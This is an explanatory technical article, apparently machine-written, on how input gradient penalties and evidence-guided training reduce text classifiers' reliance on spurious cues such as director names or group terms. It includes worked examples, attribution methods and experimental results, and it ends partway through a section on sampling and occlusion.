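# Input gradient penalties and evidence-guided training against spurious correlations in text classifiers

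## What it means for a text classifier to rely on a spurious cue

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with why those labels are correct. Input gradient penalties and evidence-guided training are two training methods meant to prevent this by changing how much individual words affect the classifier's output.

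### From words to a label

The simplest classifiers count words. The bag-of-words method, which Raschka (2026) describes in *Language Models for Text Classification*, represents a document as a vector that records how often each vocabulary word occurs in it. A logistic regression then fits one weight per word. The method takes little compute and is often good enough, but it discards word order.

Neural classifiers keep the order. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A network, typically a transformer such as Google's BERT, combines the embeddings into one summary vector. A final layer turns that vector into a score $z_c$ for each label $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

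$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Developers usually start from a network that has already been through training on large amounts of general text, and then adjust its weights on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, write for $N$ examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ as

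$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a word that merely accompanies a label can lower the loss just as well as a word that justifies it.

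Small fine-tuned classifiers remain in use in 2026, although general large language models can do the same job from a written instruction. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared the two on four standard datasets. On news topics, the best fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over labels) of 94.6, against 91.4 for the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On film reviews, the prompted model led 96.5 to 94.8, but a million requests cost between $843 and $2,120 with the prompted models and at most $33 with the fine-tuned ones. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that fine-tuned models beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 on patents, while *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment but trailed it on genre and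 topic. Stronger general models have appeared since these tests, so the accuracy figures may be out of date. For anyone with millions of texts to sort, the difference in cost probably matters more than the difference in accuracy.

### Cues that predict a label without justifying it

A spurious cue is a word or pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, so the link can fail in other data. The standard example is the word "Spielberg" in film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020) noted in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that the name goes with positive reviews because many of Spielberg's films got good ones, though the name itself conveys no praise. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that 92% of the training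 sentences containing the name in SST-2, a widely used set of film-review sentences, are positive. A classifier that has learned this link will tend to misclassify reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

Spurious cues can receive larger weights than real evidence. When Wang and Culotta fitted a bag-of-words classifier to film reviews, the weight on "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, was larger in magnitude than the weight on "failure".

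Some suspicious words, unlike a director's name, are relevant to the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts words by two probabilities, which concern a text's correct label rather than the classifier's prediction. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's label to the first text's label. "Spielberg" scores low on both, so a good classifier should ignore it.

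The word "not", by contrast, often has high necessity, because removing it from "the differential will not grow" reverses the meaning. Its sufficiency is low, because its effect depends on what it negates. A classifier would perform worse if it ignored "not", but it should not treat the word as enough to determine the label, for instance by calling every review that contains it negative.

Names of social groups are even harder to judge, because the same name can matter in one text and not in another. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". Only the first is hate speech, because it names a social group. In "I live with two women", the same word should not affect the classification. Whether a group name is spurious also depends on how the task defines its labels. Wang and Culotta, who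 were looking for toxic comments in general, count ethnic terms among the spurious words, but if hate speech is defined as requiring a protected target, such terms are part of the evidence. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), removing group names reduced false alarms on newspaper articles but made the classifier poor at detecting hate speech.

### Reliance, and three things that resemble it

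Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when someone actually changes or removes a feature of the text. To measure it, one takes texts $x_j$ that contain the cue, makes an edited version $x_j'$ of each with the cue gone and the rest as nearly the same as possible, and averages the difference in the probability of the label $y$ that the cue went with in training:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\,p(y \mid x_j) - p(y \mid x_j')\,\right]$$

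Deleting a word often leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the text is odd. Balkır and colleagues therefore had a language model fill the gap with fluent alternatives. A large change in the output is a fault if the correct label stays the same after the edit, but it is desirable if the edit reverses the meaning, for example by removing a "not".

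**Correlation in the data** does not imply reliance, because a classifier need not use every pattern available to it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes correlation from cause using a toy language of restaurant reviews, in which each sentence names a food and then praises or criticizes it. Pizza appears with praise with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ and with criticism with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$, and these probabilities are reversed for sushi. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then $(1+\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha = 0.8$ that is 90%, although swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. Conversely, if negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, it has no correlation with the label, yet adding it to a sentence flips the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful cues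 and that knowledge of the task is also needed.

Eisenstein's argument concerns labels, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows a similar gap for trained classifiers. It uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To test whether classifiers relied on a cue, the study had a language model edit it out of the pairs while keeping the correct label, and a second model checked the edits. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction label tenfold, but neither BERT nor the related model RoBERTa met the criterion for relying on it. Removing three other contradiction cues changed BERT's output but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. The edits often remove several cues together, so a measured effect is best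 read as an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

The same kind of test shows that large language models also rely on spurious cues. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) filled each of 325 hateful sentence templates with the names of seven protected groups in turn. The correct label never changes, so any change of verdict is an error. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 0.95, yet their verdicts depended on the group named in 0.9% to 10.5% of the templates. The effect can be much larger in small models. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, with prompts about hospital records and 16 diseases for which gender is irrelevant to diagnosis. Changing a single gender word in the prompt changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending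 on the disease.

An **attribution** is a score that estimates how much an input word contributed to a prediction, and the estimate can be wrong. Some methods compute the scores from derivatives inside the network, and others from the network's output on altered texts. Balkır and colleagues point out that a single score is ambiguous, because "important" can mean that changing the word would change the prediction, or that the prediction will hold as long as the word stays. For "I hate women", a sound classifier should show high importance for "women" in the first sense and low importance in the second.

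**Plausibility** is how well an attribution agrees with the words a person would mark as the reason for the label. In the sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", a reader would mark "brilliant". Suppose an attribution method gives nearly all the weight to "brilliant", but replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown name lowers the positive probability from 0.95 to 0.40. The attribution is highly plausible, even though it misses the classifier's reliance on the name. An attribution that highlighted "Spielberg" would be less plausible but would describe the classifier more accurately.

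### Measuring the damage

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on test data from the same source as the training data. It can stay high however much the classifier relies on spurious correlations, because the same correlations hold in both datasets. In the extreme, invented example below, every review names either Spielberg or Seagal, and the classifier uses only the name, predicting "positive" for Spielberg and "negative" for Seagal.

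| Review | Ordinary test | Flipped-cue test | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Positive, names Spielberg | 495 | 5 | positive | yes |
| Negative, names Spielberg | 5 | 495 | positive | no |
| Negative, names Seagal | 495 | 5 | negative | yes |
| Positive, names Seagal | 5 | 495 | negative | no |
| **Accuracy** | **99%** | **1%** | | |

The right-hand count comes from a flipped-cue test, in which the cue appears with the opposite label from the one it went with in training. A classifier that read the reviewers' opinions could score 99% on both this test and the ordinary one, so the ordinary score does not distinguish it from a classifier that uses only the names. Cross-entropy does little to prevent reliance on the names during training. If the training data have the same proportions, assigning each label a probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, and a classifier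 that uses only the names can reduce this to 0.06. Little loss then remains to push the weights towards the words that express opinions.

Real classifiers usually combine relevant evidence with spurious cues, so the drop in accuracy is less complete. In 2023 Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that "book" appeared only in positive training examples and "movie" only in negative ones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 95.7% accuracy on test data with the same correlations, but 53.3% on reviews that contained those words without the correlations. The lower score is close to chance, as expected when a cue is no longer informative. Reversing the cue could push accuracy well below 50%.

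Worst-group accuracy can reveal the same problem within a single test set. It is the lowest accuracy among groups formed by dividing the examples by label and cue. In the table's ordinary test it would be 0%, because the classifier gets all five negative Spielberg reviews wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava measured it for BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups formed from the two labels and eight identities mentioned in the comments. Average accuracy was 92.6% and worst-group accuracy was 59.0%. The measure can only reveal reliance on cues that someone thought to use in forming the groups.

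Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source or with different correlations. It is the measure closest to the practical concern, but it can fall for several reasons. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence does not imply the second. The model got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on shared words. The HANS pairs also contain passive constructions and adverbs that are rare in MNLI, so reliance on shared words cannot explain the whole drop.

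An effective remedy may also lower a classifier's overall score. When Wang and Culotta removed suspected spurious words from their film-review classifier, its score (the area under the ROC curve) rose by up to 20 points on sentences where those words had hurt its predictions and fell by about as much where they had helped. The second kind was more common, and the overall score fell.

Input gradient penalties and evidence-guided training both add a term to the training loss, giving $\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$, where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the new term counts. An input gradient penalty takes the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to the word embeddings and pushes it towards zero wherever a mask of zeros and ones marks a word that should not matter. Evidence-guided training pulls the attributions towards evidence spans, the words that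 people marked as the reason for the label. Researchers call both methods explanation regularisation. Both act directly on attributions at the training examples, in the expectation that reliance will change too.

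## Penalising the input gradient

The input gradient lists, for every number that goes into a classifier, how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay the same. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_D$ and an output $f$, such as the probability of the label "positive", it is the vector

$$\nabla_x f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

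An entry in the input gradient that is far from zero means that a small change to that input would shift the output. Training software already computes derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights by backpropagation, which works from the output back through the layers. Continuing back to the inputs gives the input gradient and takes roughly as much computation as a prediction.

### The gradient and the decision boundary

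The decision boundary of a two-label classifier is the set of inputs at which both labels have a probability of 0.5. Moving along the boundary leaves the probability unchanged, so the derivative in any direction $v$ along it is zero. That derivative equals the dot product $\nabla_x f \cdot v$, so the input gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. At an input away from the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the contour of equal probability through that input.

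A classifier with two features shows why this matters for spurious cues. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a film review contains "brilliant" and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ do the same for "Spielberg". A logistic classifier computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}, \qquad \nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,(w_1, w_2)$$

so the gradient always points along the weights. With weights (1, 2), the boundary is the sloping line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$, and a change in $x_2$ alone can cross it. With weights (3, 0), the boundary is the line $x_1 = 0$, which runs parallel to the $x_2$ axis, and no change in $x_2$ can cross it. Pushing the second entry of the gradient to zero thus turns the boundary until the director's name has no effect. A neural network's boundary is curved, so there the gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one input.

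### From uniform smoothing to a mask

The first penalties on the input gradient had nothing to do with spurious cues. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network whose output would not change when an image of a character changed slightly. They added a term to the loss that depends on the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and found that the network then did better on new characters. They developed the method, double backpropagation, further in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). In its classical form the loss is

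$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) notes that researchers have rediscovered input gradient penalties several times, mostly as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. The paper's tests on images showed gains in accuracy, especially when training data were scarce.

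This penalty covers all inputs equally. It makes the classifier smoother, but it lowers the influence of "brilliant" as readily as that of "Spielberg". Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, restricted it to inputs that should not matter. They used the following loss, written here with $m$ for the mask:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n,d}\left(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\right)^{2} \;+\; \beta\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

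The first term is the cross-entropy, summed over examples $n$ and labels $k$. The classifier gives label $k$ the probability $p_{nk}$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest.

The second term, the penalty, uses a mask whose entry $m_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should be irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. For each marked input, the penalty squares the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that input, so positive and negative influences count alike. The term disappears if the mask is all zeros. A mask of all ones gives a uniform penalty much like Drucker and Le Cun's, and Ross later used this setting to defend against adversarial examples.

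The third term is standard weight decay, which pulls all the network's weights $\theta_i$ towards zero. Ross and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001.

Summing the log-probabilities over all labels may look odd, since the classifier's decision depends on which label comes out on top. In a talk on the paper, Ross and colleagues interpreted the sum as a distance from total uncertainty: apart from its sign, it is the number of labels times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform guess. Its gradient is

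$$\nabla_x \sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k (1-Kp_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

for $K$ labels with scores $z_k$. In the two-label logistic classifier this reduces to $(1-2p)\,(w_1,w_2)$. At $p = 0.953$ the factor $1-2p$ is about −0.91, whereas the corresponding factor for the plain probability, $p(1-p)$, is only 0.045. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore fade as the classifier became confident on its training examples, and the penalty on the summed logs does not. That probably helps to explain why the log version worked best in their trials. Using only the predicted label's log-probability gave comparable though slightly less stable results.

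### Why the penalty only shrinks gradients

A loss could instead reward large gradients on the words that justify the label. Ross and colleagues gave two reasons against this. First, the gradient on a relevant input should often be small, because a classifier that is already sure of its answer barely reacts to a small change. Second, no one knows in advance how large that gradient should be, whereas the gradient on an irrelevant input should be zero. The first reason holds for the gradient of the probability but not for that of the summed log-probabilities, which grows with confidence in a logistic classifier. Their loss uses the summed log-probabilities, so their argument depends mainly on the second reason.

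Each example has its own mask, which suits words whose relevance depends on context, such as the names of social groups. Deleting such a word from the vocabulary would remove it even where it is evidence. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to removal because people make mistakes when marking inputs, and a penalised classifier can still use a wrongly marked word if it lowers the cross-entropy enough.

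Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$ if those data contain the same spurious cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are of similar size. In their test on images, setting $\lambda$ off by a factor of ten made little difference. At much higher values, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

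### A tie that cross-entropy cannot break

In a positive review that contains both "brilliant" and "Spielberg", both features are 1. The two sets of weights from before both give this review a total score of 3, so the probability and the cross-entropy are the same. The mask marks only "Spielberg". The penalties in the table leave out the factor $\lambda$.

| Weights on "brilliant" and "Spielberg" | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
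|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Squared penalty on "Spielberg" only | 3.28 | 0 |
| Squared penalty on both words | 4.10 | 7.37 |
| Probability after removing "Spielberg" | 0.731 | 0.953 |

For the first classifier, the penalised derivative is $(1 - 2\times 0.953)\times 2 \approx -1.81$, and its square is 3.28. For the second it is zero, so any positive $\lambda$ breaks the tie in favour of the classifier that ignores the name. The two also rely on the name to different degrees, since removing it lowers the first classifier's probability by 0.22 and leaves the second's unchanged (last row).

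The uniform penalty in the fourth row, by contrast, is lower for the classifier that uses the name, because spreading a total of 3 over two weights gives a smaller sum of squares (5) than putting it all on one (9). Weight decay has the same effect. Neither kind of general smoothing can be expected to remove a spurious cue, and here both would help to keep it.

The factor $1-2p$ also makes the penalty zero when the classifier is undecided, even if it relies on a word it should ignore. Suppose another review contains "Spielberg", with a weight of 2, and "dull", with a weight of −2. The probability is then 0.5 and the penalty is zero, although removing the name would lower the probability to 0.12. In a logistic classifier this is harmless, since the same weight incurs a penalty on other reviews. In a neural network, a word's influence can vary from one text to the next, so a zero penalty on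 an undecided example is little evidence that the network ignores the word there.

### One score per word

When the inputs are word embeddings, the gradient has one entry for each number in each embedding. BERT's standard version uses 768 numbers per token, so a review of 20 tokens has 15,360 entries. A single entry means nothing to a reader, so nobody could mark them separately. The mask therefore has one entry per token, repeated across all 768 positions. If a word is split into several tokens, the mask has to cover all of them.

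Adding up the squared entries for token $t$ gives $\lVert g_t \rVert^2$, the squared length of its gradient vector $g_t$. The length can serve as the token's attribution, measuring how strongly the output responds to the token but not in which direction. A common alternative is the dot product $g_t \cdot e_t$ with the embedding $e_t$, which keeps the sign and estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. If $g_t = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $e_t = (0.8, 0.6)$, for example, the length is 0.5 but the dot product is 0, so a penalty on the length would act on this token while a penalty on the dot product would not.

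Both scores extrapolate from very small changes, whereas editing a text replaces one embedding with a quite different one. This can cause errors even with the logistic classifier. With weights (1, 2), the gradient of the probability with respect to the name is 0.09, so the estimated drop from removing the name is 0.09, but the actual drop is 0.22. Other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, measure how the output changes over a longer path.

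A mask over words also requires the cue to sit in particular words. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the squared penalty but applies it to a direction in a chosen layer's activations that represents a concept such as gender. This direction replaces the mask, but it has to be estimated first.

### Second derivatives and what they cost

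Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of the whole loss with respect to each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so differentiating it again produces mixed second derivatives, of the form $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x$. In the logistic example, the penalised quantity is $g = (1-2p)\,w_2$, and its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is

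$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_2} = (1-2p) - 2p(1-p)\,x_2 w_2$$

The first part comes from the weight itself and the second from the change in $p$. Because $p$ depends on both weights, the penalty on "Spielberg" also affects the weight on "brilliant".

If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty lowers the useful weight on "brilliant" as well as the spurious weight on "Spielberg", because a less confident prediction has a smaller penalty. At weights (1, 2), setting $\lambda$ to 0.015 makes the penalty and the cross-entropy about equal. The derivative of the loss is then about −0.038 for "brilliant" and +0.012 for "Spielberg". Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so the first rises and the second falls, as intended. With $\lambda = 1$, the derivatives are about +0.61 and +3.88, so both weights fall.

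A program can train with the penalty without storing the full table of second derivatives, by treating the calculation of the input gradient as an extension of the network and backpropagating through the result. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) counted the large linear operations, such as matrix multiplications, that this requires for a network of $L$ layers. Ordinary training needs $2L-1$. Classical double backpropagation needs $4L-1$, because it can reuse the gradient of the loss. Penalising the gradient of some other output, such as the summed log-probabilities, generally needs $5L-2$. For 12 layers the counts are 23, 47 and 58, so a training step with the masked penalty takes about two and a half times as much computation as an ordinary one. The penalty adds no computation to prediction.

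Etmann also examined whether ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, could interfere with training under this penalty. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, so its input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Training still works because the gradient within a piece depends on the network's weights, and averaging over a batch of examples smooths out many of the jumps.

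Training a transformer with an input gradient penalty requires differentiating through the backward pass. Most current software computes attention with FlashAttention, a fast routine that avoids storing the full table of comparisons between tokens, but FlashAttention does not support this step (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026, *FlashBoB*). The standard PyTorch code does, but it ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on a single attention layer, using a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The replacement routine introduced in *FlashBoB* handled 262,144 tokens on the same hardware.

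*GradMem* (2026) also differentiates through attention twice, though for a different purpose, and its measurements give a rough idea of the time and memory needed at moderate lengths. At 1,024 tokens, a backward pass took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 gigabytes, which a custom routine reduced to 600 milliseconds and 30 gigabytes. The extra time and memory are probably tolerable for a small classifier of reviews or comments, but they may make the method unusable for long documents and large models.

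### The experiments of 2017

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Most runs used $\lambda = 1000$. They generally built datasets that a classifier could solve by more than one rule, and checked whether the mask could determine which rule the network learned.

The simplest dataset, toy colours, contained 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the mask covered the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. This required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them. Over a wide range of settings between the two extremes, the network used a mixture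 of both rules.

The evidence that the network switched rules was the location of its largest input gradients, but the penalty acts directly on those gradients. Testing the network on images where the two rules disagree would have been more convincing. Still, only two rules give high accuracy on this dataset, so a network that remained accurate without relying on the corners must have used the other rule.

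Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners instead reduced accuracy when there were few training examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

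**Iris-Cancer.** The second dataset joined two unrelated tables, so each of its 100 rows held 30 measurements of a breast tumour and four of an iris flower. Each flower species always appeared with the same tumour class. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the four flower measurements were missing from the test data. With a penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost identical whether or not the test data included them. This is better evidence than the gradients in the colour images because it comes from removing the cue.

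The third dataset, Decoy MNIST, used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square encoded the digit, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shades were random. The unpenalised network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network scored 96% in testing on ordinary digits without squares. The paper reports that the penalised network matched that 96% baseline, but gives no separate figure for it.

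Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, later reran the experiment and found a large but less complete recovery. The penalty raised accuracy averaged over groups of images from 63.9% to 92.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. They argue that the penalty needs weight decay to work well. In a strongly curved network, the gradient on a masked input can be near zero at one point and large a short distance away. Weight decay flattens the network and makes the gradient more stable, but it also makes the relevant inputs harder to learn from.

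**20 Newsgroups.** Text played a smaller part in the 2017 paper. The classifier distinguished posts in an atheism forum from posts in a Christianity forum with 94% accuracy. Its input was a list of 5,000 word frequencies rather than embeddings, with common words weighted down, so the gradient had one entry for each vocabulary word, including words not in the post.

Ross and colleagues mainly used this dataset to compare input gradients with LIME, a method that alters a text many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The two methods largely picked out the same words as important. Some were sensible, such as "church" for Christianity, and others were plainly spurious, such as "edu" for atheism. The gradients took about half a millisecond per post and LIME took 2.6 seconds. That difference matters for training, which recomputes the attributions at every step.

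However, no one marked "edu" or any other word as irrelevant, and the test set contained no planted or reversed cue. The penalty was applied to this classifier only with masks that a program generated from an earlier classifier's gradients. The experiment therefore could not show whether penalising a known misleading word makes a text classifier stop relying on it. The paper's positive results come from images and tables of measurements. Ghitu and colleagues later tested the penalty on film reviews with a planted cue, where it raised average accuracy from 50.0% to 71.4%, a clear improvement but a smaller one than on the digits.

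### Finding another explanation without a mask

Often nobody knows beforehand which inputs are misleading. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure they called "find another explanation", which builds masks automatically and trains a series of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier without a penalty and compute its input gradient on every training example.
2. Mark each entry whose magnitude is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. They often used $c = 0.67$, which typically marked 2% to 5% of the entries.
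3. Train a new classifier with a penalty on the marked entries.
4. Compute the new classifier's gradients, add its largest entries to the mask, and train again.
5. Stop when accuracy drops or the gradients no longer change.

This produces a set of classifiers that reach similar accuracy using different features, and someone who knows the subject then chooses among them. On the colour images, the first classifier used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second classifier recovered the baseline accuracy, although no one had pointed out the grey squares. Some of the last classifiers used the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later classifiers had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than the first. On the newsgroup posts, the most influential words changed from one classifier to the next, but test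 accuracy was unstable.

The procedure cannot distinguish a cue from real evidence. If the first classifier relies on both "Spielberg" and "brilliant", the mask includes both words and the second classifier is penalised for using either. The procedure works best when the first classifier depends almost entirely on the cue, as with the grey squares, but real text classifiers usually rely on both cues and evidence.

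*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes an extreme case in which training networks one after another fails. One class has two positive features and the other has two negative ones, so either feature alone would separate the classes perfectly, giving two quite different solutions to find. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features equally. Both features then enter the mask at once, and every later network trains under a uniform penalty that no longer favours one feature over the other. To fix this, Ross trained all the classifiers in the set at the same time.

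## Penalising attributions on words known to mislead

Developers sometimes know in advance which words mislead a classifier. Names of social groups, for example, are known to cause false alarms in toxicity classifiers. A developer can list such words, and the mask then covers every occurrence of them. The simplest way to use the list is to delete the words from all texts. Penalising their attributions takes more work, so it is only worthwhile if it works better than deletion, and it can only work if the attribution reflects how much a word matters to the prediction.

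### When the gradient misses a large effect

Suppose a comment has a logit of −2 for the label "toxic" (the logit is the score that the logistic function turns into a probability), and a group name adds 8 to it. Let $x$ be 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. With the name, the logit is 6, so

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 0.998, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = 8\,p(1-p) \approx 0.02$$

Without the name, the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Removing the name lowers the probability by 0.88, about 45 times the gradient's estimate. The gradient measures only the slope at a logit of 6, where the logistic curve is almost flat. Researchers call this saturation. The squared gradient is 0.0004, so a penalty on it would be tiny.

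The 2017 loss avoids this case, because the gradient of the summed log-probabilities stays large when the classifier is confident. But functions earlier in the network can also be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ back to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Taking the logarithm does not help, since anything computed from $f$ has a zero gradient there too.

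### Attributions that allow for saturation

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be a sequence of all-zero embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum over the entries of its embedding. In the example of the group name, the path runs from $x=0$ to $x=1$:

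| Position on the path, $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0.84 | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The plain gradient is the last entry. The trapezium rule on these five points gives 0.85, and the exact integral is 0.88, which is the actual drop.

When several inputs change, their integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. An input that the output depends on can still get an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Since $x_1$ is smaller all along the path, it gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A penalty on the attribution of $x_2$ would therefore be zero, even though setting $x_2$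 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain formal requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions.

**Contextual decomposition** works on the logits, so a flat logistic curve does not affect it. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a vector $h_t$ forward as memory. At each step the method splits this vector in two:

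$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the part that comes only from a chosen word or phrase, and $\gamma_t$ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its context. After the last word, at step $T$, the final layer $W$ turns the memory into logits $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. In the group-name example, these two terms would be 8 and −2.

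The difficulty is that an LSTM passes sums through curved functions such as tanh. To divide $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ between its inputs, the method works out how much $y_1$ adds if it comes first and how much if it comes second, and takes the average:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both inputs are 3, each gets about 0.5, although the derivative at their sum, 6, is only 0.00002. An LSTM also multiplies such terms together. The method expands each product, puts the terms that involve only the phrase in $\beta$, and leaves the mixed terms in $\gamma$.

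Murdoch and colleagues tried the method on the phrase "used to be my favorite". It scored "favorite" as positive, while integrated gradients and three other methods scored the word as neutral or negative because of its context. The method's split is only approximate, so it cannot give a word's exact effect on the prediction, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out.

**Sampling and occlusion** edits the text instead of calculating derivatives:

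1. Choose a word $w$ and a window of words around it.
2. Have a language model fill the window with several alternative contexts.
3. For each version, compute the difference in logit between "hate" and "not hate", first with the word in place and then with a padding token instead.
4. Average the changes over all versions.

If $s$ is the difference in logit, the score is

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

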